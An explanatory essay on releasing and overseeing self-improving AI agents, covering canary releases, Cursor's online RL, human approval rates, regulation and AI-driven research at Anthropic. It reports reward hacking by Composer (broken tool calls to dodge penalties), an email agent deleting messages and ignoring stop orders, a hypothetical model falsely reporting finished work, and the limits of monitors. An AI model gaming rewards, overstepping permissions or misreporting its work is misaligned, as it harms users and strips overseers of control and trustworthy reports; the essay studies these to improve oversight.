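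In a shadow run, the current version handles the live cases while the new version receives the same cases and only logs its answers. The ticket sorter's new prompt line, described earlier, changed the result for 17 of 300 held-out tickets. At that rate, the two versions would disagree on about 28 of a day's 500 tickets, and staff would need to read only those. If they disagree on 100, the live tickets probably differ from the recorded ones, and the operator should find out how before going further.

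The new version needs read-only access during the shadow run, or its actions will take effect. The operator should also freeze that version, because if the agent keeps adding to its memory, customers will get a version that nobody has tested by replay. A separate copy can keep learning and supply the next candidate.

Like replay, a shadow run works best for single decisions, because a question that only the new version generates never reaches the customer and so gets no answer.

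### Canary release and wider release

In a canary release, the new version's answers take effect for a small share of live cases. The operator should pick those cases at random rather than from one office, whose tickets may be unusually easy.

A 5% share would give the ticket sorter 25 tickets a day. Suppose the current version misfiles 14% of tickets, and the operator will stop the canary if the new one misfiles 13 or more of its first 50. This rule would stop an equally good version about 2% of the time. It would catch a version with a 30% error rate about 78% of the time, after two days. Confirming a five-point improvement would take hundreds of tickets, so evidence that a version is better has to come mainly from the replay. The canary is meant to catch serious damage while staff can still recheck every ticket by hand.

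A canary misses most rare errors. If a version handles n cases without a severe error, the operator can be 95% confident that its rate of severe errors is below about 3/n. Two weeks at 25 tickets a day without a severe error give n = 350 and a limit of 0.86%. At 500 tickets a day, a rate within that limit could still mean four severe errors daily, so the operator can't relax the monitoring after a clean canary.

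Some problems become noticeable only at higher volume. A version that sends an extra 10% of its tickets to the billing team adds two or three a day during the canary, too few for anyone to notice, but 50 a day after full release. Raising the new version's share of tickets in steps, say to 25% and then 100%, gives the billing team time to complain before full release.

Anthropic released auto mode this way. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company tested the mode internally and with outside attackers, and made it the default for individuals and small teams on 14 August. It stayed optional for large companies for the time being so that their administrators could review the change. Users could switch back, which made each step easy to reverse.

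### Products that learn from live users

The four stages might take the ticket sorter a month, while its improvement process could propose a new version every week. The operator can release versions less often than the agent proposes them, or look for a faster release process.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises against letting the agent change itself while it works, although that is the fastest option. Its *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* warns that user feedback is noisy and that a bad automatic update reaches every copy of the agent. It tells developers to record whether each tool call worked, whether the task succeeded and whether the user got what they wanted. They should then use these records to improve the prompts offline and release the result gradually. AWS also recommends alarms on the feedback system, since a silent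 failure there would stop the agent from improving.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, works much faster. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a high reward more likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

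0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The training method needs data from the version it is updating, so Cursor has to release each new version to users quickly. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This implies that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with about a fifth fewer interruptions.

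About 33 million requests arrive in a two-hour cycle, so Christiano's k is very large. But the loss from one bad suggestion is close to zero, because the programmer keeps typing.

Composer, Cursor's programming agent, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that can produce a new version about every five hours. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

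Cursor trains on live use mainly because it can simulate a computer much better than it can simulate the person using it. Models can also sometimes recognise a simulation, as a Cursor researcher says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

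Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users complain when the work is bad. That is true of faults users notice, but a user may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw for months, and the agent will still be rewarded for it.

Cursor's practice is closer to AWS's advice than it looks, because Composer doesn't change in the middle of a job and each new version has to pass tests. The larger difference is how much time there is to detect slow damage. Cursor can accept a short test because programmers review much of the work and usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, though it expects responses to take longer as agents take on longer tasks. Few other companies could copy the method, since each update uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A help desk with 500 tickets a day would produce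 so little data that its agent would mostly be training on noise.

### How much protection does human approval give?

Requiring a person to approve each risky action may be a weak safeguard when live work begins, because people approve almost everything. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts in figures Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% in figures it published in August. These rates alone aren't proof that users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

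Anthropic's August report also describes a more direct test, in which a research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

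The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support its new default. A comparison of real sessions gave a similar result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

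People object more often when the decision is larger. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but the gap suggests that they do read them. An operator could ask people to approve plans and large payments, and let software block forbidden actions. The operator can also test the reviewers by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a bad request. Careful review matters more with a self-improving agent, because it may record a careless approval as a success.

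The agent's own arguments can weaken a reviewer's judgement. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. Human reviewers usually see them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a realistic statistical problem, advising a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme.

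In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that the analysts made four decisions about method, each between two defensible options, and then a recommendation. For each choice, the agent made the best honest case for one option, which was picked by a coin flip without the analysts' knowledge. The analysts sided with the agent on 86% of the decisions about method, where chance would give 50%. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

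Forming an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069).

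Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't measure how often experts accept bad advice. It also covered only one task. But it does show that a reviewer's agreement with an agent is weak evidence that the agent is right.

The same deference can inflate the ticket sorter's score, since staff may solve a misfiled ticket where it landed instead of moving it. During the canary, the operator can have someone label a random sample of tickets without seeing the agent's choices. If the agent disagrees with these blind labels much more often than with the queues where the tickets were resolved, the evaluator's score is too high.

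### Legal limits on systems that change after release

Routing internal tickets raises few legal questions, but hiring, lending and medicine have rules about changing a system after its release. The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

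Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

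The exception might cover a hiring agent that may reword its interview questions within stated limits and must pass a stated test each time. A declaration that the agent will rewrite itself whenever its score improves probably wouldn't be specific enough. Official guidance should eventually make this clearer, but the Commission's AI Office was still developing it in June, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

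These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, moved from 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Providers will still need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

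The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical software. Congress authorised it in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI two years later. A manufacturer can submit a three-part predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device.

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
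- The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures on X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol might require that the program still find at least 95% of fractures on a fixed set of test images. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker needs no new application to release a version that passes, but it can't release one that fails. Using the program to find tumours would be a new purpose outside the plan.

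The protocol works much like an update gate, except that a regulator examines the protocol before launch. Both can accommodate an agent that tunes a few listed parts against a fixed test much more easily than one that writes tools nobody anticipated.

### The email agent that worked on a test inbox

An agent can fail in a new setting even when the job stays the same. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting messages without her approval.

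Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. Over three minutes, she asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then twice told it to stop. It kept issuing commands to clear old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

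Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job compresses its earlier history to make room. Here, the compressed history left out her instruction to wait. Compaction may not be the full cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

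The user and the task stayed the same, but the test inbox was too small to reveal a fault that appeared with more data. Yue's safeguard was an instruction in the conversation, which the agent could lose while keeping its permission to delete mail. An account that allowed reading but not deleting would have protected the emails even if the agent lost the instruction. The stop control also has to work from outside the agent, because an agent that ignores one instruction may also ignore an instruction to stop.

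### What a good record proves about another domain

Suppose the ticket sorter has filed 10,000 tickets without a severe error. By the 3/n rule, its severe error rate on such tickets is probably below 0.03%. But a self-improving agent changes over time. If the current version has handled only the last 500 tickets, those tickets show only that its rate is probably below 0.6%. Neither figure applies to refunds, where the inputs and possible mistakes are different.

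An agent's skills may carry over, but unevenly, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's results on two programming benchmarks showed. The evidence on whether good conduct carries over is also mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

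Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that one kind of training stayed narrow. A self-improving agent in its first domain learns mostly from scored examples of one job, which resembles the training that failed to carry over. Its operator therefore has little reason to assume that caution learned on tickets will extend to payments.

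An agent can carry harmful habits into a second domain even when its good habits don't carry over. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues described earlier, lessons from fixing bugs made an agent more willing to write harmful code. An operator should expect some unwanted effects of the first domain in the second.

The operator's record is more useful than the agent's. If the team has caught bad updates within a day and restored old versions in ten minutes, it has shown that it can run a self-improving agent, although new software may slow the team down.

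Operators can also enter a second domain without deciding to. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that users' growing trust may have contributed. Operators could similarly let a ticket sorter answer simple questions, then change customers' accounts, with each step seeming like a small extension of the last.

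### Tests to repeat before the second domain

If the company also wants its ticket sorter to draft refund decisions, it should repeat the readiness checks described earlier and retest any result that depended on the first domain.

| What to test | Why the earlier result may not hold | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | It compared queues and has never judged a refund | Compare its verdicts with those of two experienced clerks |
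| Memory and learned rules | A lesson may be wrong in the new setting | Run the agent with and without them on held-out refund claims |
| Permissions and limits | New tools allow new kinds of damage | Have the agent attempt forbidden actions on test accounts |
| Long jobs | A larger history may push out instructions | Use full-sized records and continue past at least one compaction |
| Stopping and rollback | The payment system keeps its own records | Stop the agent halfway through a job and time the recovery |
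| Correction delay | A wrong refund may go unnoticed for weeks | Plant known errors in the drafts and time how long staff take to find them |
| Reviewers | Clerks may approve out of habit | Have them decide some claims before they see the draft |

The memory test matters most for a self-improving agent. While sorting tickets, the agent may have noted that "frozen" usually refers to the app. That note helps with technical faults, but in a refund claim the word may refer to a frozen bank account, and the note would mislead the agent. The operator can run three versions on the same refund claims: the original agent, the improved agent without its memory, and the improved agent with it. If the original does best, the operator should use it to start the new domain.

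Using a separate copy of the agent for each domain keeps a bad lesson about refunds from affecting ticket sorting. It also keeps useful lessons from spreading, so a company may prefer to share some lessons between the copies. In that case, every update made for refunds also has to pass the ticket tests, including the separate set of hacked-account reports.

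## Is AI research a low-stakes place to begin?

AI research seems to meet the main conditions for a good first domain. Experiments run on computers, many produce a numerical score, and a failed run wastes little besides computing time. Nearly all the experiments in autoresearch, described earlier, produced nothing useful, but they harmed no one.

Agents are also good at this kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new model. The model has to speed up the training code for a small AI model as much as possible while the code still passes fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so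 it doesn't show how much agents would speed up real training runs.

In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of a gap that they closed:

score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

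### How cheap experiments become a high-stakes programme

Suppose a developer lets an agent run 1,000 experiments on small models at $20 each. The agent finds 20 changes that raise the score, and the developer uses all of them to train its next large model. The experiments cost $20,000 in total, and none of them can lose more than $20. (These figures are invented.)

One of the 20 changes rewards the model for finishing tasks quickly. As a side effect, the model falsely claims to have finished work in one answer out of 100,000. The old model never did this, and the score doesn't measure it. A test of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no false claims. Once the new model answers 500 million requests a day, it makes 5,000 false claims daily, or 300,000 if the developer takes 60 days to notice.

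The developer also uses the new model to run the next round of experiments, and some of the model's reports on that round are false too. If the flaw becomes 50% more common with each generation, it will be 7.6 times as common after five more generations.

The $20 is the cost of running an experiment. Adopting its result is a separate decision, and Christiano's measure of how much harm one decision can do, described earlier, includes all the later consequences. A change to a widely used model affects all of its users and the users of any later model that it helps to build.

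The 50% is an assumption, and flaws might shrink from one generation to the next. Anthropic says its models might become good enough at research to solve alignment problems that people haven't, or today's rare misbehaviour might compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". The company says it is least certain about this part of the future.

### How much of the research AI already does

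On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It rated the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, autonomous | Everything, from identifying the problem to deploying a solution | None |
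| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | About 65% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, down to nothing at AL0 | Under 10% |

News reports often gave the second figure as about 90%, which is the share at AL3 or above and includes the 26%. The share that Claude leads was below 1% in February.

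The ratings are rough. Anthropic calls its index a prototype and based it on internal records such as Slack messages. Epoch AI compiled the underlying list of more than 60 research tasks from a literature review and brainstorming, and calls the list a first attempt. The index also measures who does the work, so it can't show how much faster the research goes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to study the speed of its AI progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's more cautious overall judgement that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly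 doubled in pace and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That can be compatible with a mere doubling overall, because the parts of a process that don't speed up hold back the rest. This is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work a times as fast, the whole process becomes

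1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

times as fast. With a = 12, the whole process doubles in speed when s is about 55%. Staff may also have overestimated their gains, as Anthropic thinks they did in an earlier poll.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is fair, but it also means that secrecy will probably increase as the risk does.

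METR's access did lead to one correction. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, not on current ones.

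### Who watches 30,000 agents?

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitor screens every action before it takes effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitor misses a lot.

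A second system reads the records afterwards and looks for problems that develop slowly or across several agents. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. People see about one flagged transcript in 2,000 and depend on software to pick the right one. If the software doesn't recognise a flaw, the correction delay could be very long.

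Anthropic also reported that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out itself. The company calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

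OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI says it has built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

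Google has been vaguer. Logan Kilpatrick, one of its managers, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini's training, described earlier, is a modest and well-documented case.

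### Clune's reasons for going ahead

Some researchers accept that the stakes are very high but think the work should continue. Jeff Clune gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which works on self-improving AI. He also co-wrote a paper in *Science* that urges humanity to prioritize AI safety.

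Clune's first reason is that the benefits outweigh the risks. He expects superintelligent AI to cure diseases, create abundance and provide almost free education. These gains would be enormous, but they support advanced AI in general. The case for self-improving AI in particular depends on how much sooner or more cheaply it would deliver them. A delay would do serious harm, because people would die of curable diseases in the meantime. But a loss of control might be permanent, and Clune doesn't say here how likely he thinks it is.

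Clune also believes that humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should help build it. This is a reasonable argument for one researcher's career choice, but a weaker one for founding a company, because another competitor may push the others to hurry. The premise is also uncertain. If many leading researchers stopped, they might delay self-improving AI, and the extra time could be useful even if they couldn't prevent it.

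The third reason is that self-improving methods can make AI safer. Clune and his colleagues have built systems that automatically search other models for surprising abilities and failures, which developers can fix. The Claude agents that closed 97% of the gap also support this view, since they were working on a safety problem. But a search can report only the failures its evaluator recognises. The same skills also speed up other research, and by Anthropic's conservative count, 88% of the computing for its AI-driven research goes to non-safety work.

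### Warnings, waiting periods and bans

Anthropic warns that AI may become harder to understand or control once models speed up the work of building their successors, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Part of the difficulty is scale, since no staff could read everything 30,000 agents do. Whether control gets harder also depends on how fast monitoring improves, which nobody outside the company can measure yet.

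Ben Horowitz, a technology investor, doubts that a runaway cycle is near. He says it would need lower computing requirements, faster training, stronger capabilities and gains that continue over later generations. "Zero of those four have been met," he said in October, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in that assessment. The disagreement matters less for a deployment decision than for forecasts of how quickly AI will advance, because a harmful change in the training of one widely used model does damage even if no cycle ever starts. METR (2026) had made the related point in May that AI could add to the risk by greatly accelerating research long before automating all of it.

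In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called fully automated self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. For its first 14 days, a newly trained Anthropic model that advances the frontier may now do safety research but may not work on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

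A waiting period gives people time to find a flaw before the next model inherits it. Anthropic's own record suggests that 14 days is short, since the false murder tip and the January incident described earlier took months to find. Nobody was looking for those incidents at the time, though, so a deliberate search should be faster. An ordinary operator can borrow the idea by letting a new version of an agent propose changes to itself only after it has done a few weeks of live work.

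Critics object to who would be in charge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify either the delay or the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. It concedes that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company also reported a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries about a regulator that nobody supervises and rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Outside evaluators would address the objection about verification but not the one about the expense of following the rules.

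Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. In September, they announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, regardless of how its developers built it.

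The best argument for a ban, whether on superintelligence or on recursive self-improvement, is that it doesn't rely on anyone catching a flaw in time. That matters most if some errors are permanent. But it is hard to decide what a ban on recursive self-improvement should cover. A ban on AI that builds its successor with no human involvement wouldn't stop any of Anthropic's measured work today, because none of it is at AL5. A ban on any AI help with training new models would cover most of the company's research, and perhaps a ticket sorter that retrains on last month's corrections. A line between AL3 and AL4 would target the fastest-growing work, but the developers assign those ratings themselves.

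Enforcement is also hard. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead. It says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The bill directs the US government to seek international agreements, which would help only if countries found a way to check on one another.

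A milder proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would prepare for such decisions by having the US standards agency NIST track how far AI is improving itself. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring wouldn't prevent harm by itself, but METR's correction of Anthropic's risk report suggests that outside measurement is worth having.

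### Can limits make a research project low-stakes again?

Much depends on where the results go, and many research projects never come near a widely used model.

| Project | What happens if the agent's bad change gets through | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a small model that nobody uses | Someone deletes the model | The researcher |
| Speeding up training code without changing its results | Computing time goes to waste | The developer |
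| Retraining the model in one company's ticket sorter | Tickets go to the wrong queues until rollback | Staff and customers of that company |
| Changing the rewards that train a widely used model | The model behaves worse in ways that tests may miss | Its users, and users of later models that it helps to build |

A limit on computing keeps the first project harmless, because five minutes on one processor can't produce a dangerous model. But the limit doesn't stop others from using what the agent learns. The 20 improvements from autoresearch also worked on a larger model, so anyone could copy them into a more consequential project. The stakes would then depend on that project's safeguards.

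In a large laboratory, limiting one model may shift work to other models. OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August, after early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing devoted to Astra fell by 59.2% in the training experiments OpenAI analysed. Other models' share of the hardware grew by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction served its purpose, which was to secure Astra, but it would have done little to slow research overall.

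Narrow objectives work better when someone can verify that nothing else has changed. If a faster program gives exactly the same results as the old one, it can't introduce a new flaw into the model it trains. Google's checks on AlphaEvolve's changes to low-level code, described earlier, followed this principle. A goal such as "raise the benchmark score" looks just as narrow, but it leaves the agent free to change the model's behaviour in any way the benchmark doesn't measure. Even a fully verified speed-up makes the next model arrive sooner. That effect is negligible for a small company but may be the most important one for a leading developer.

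Human review can protect against flaws, but Anthropic says that its agents already write code faster than people can check it, so review has become a bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if review originally took 10% of the time and everything else became instantaneous, the whole process could run only ten times as fast. Review is useful partly because it slows the process down, but that also makes it the step that a company in a race has most reason to drop. Automated review is only a partial substitute. Anthropic found that a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

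Reviewers can do more good if they concentrate on the changes that are adopted. In the invented example, nobody could study 1,000 experiments closely, but a small team could spend a day on each of the 20 changes that went into the next model. They would probably question a reward for speed, but they couldn't see from the code that it causes one false claim in 100,000 answers. They would need to test about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A developer can run a test that large, but it would catch the false claims only if someone thought to check whether the model really finished the work.
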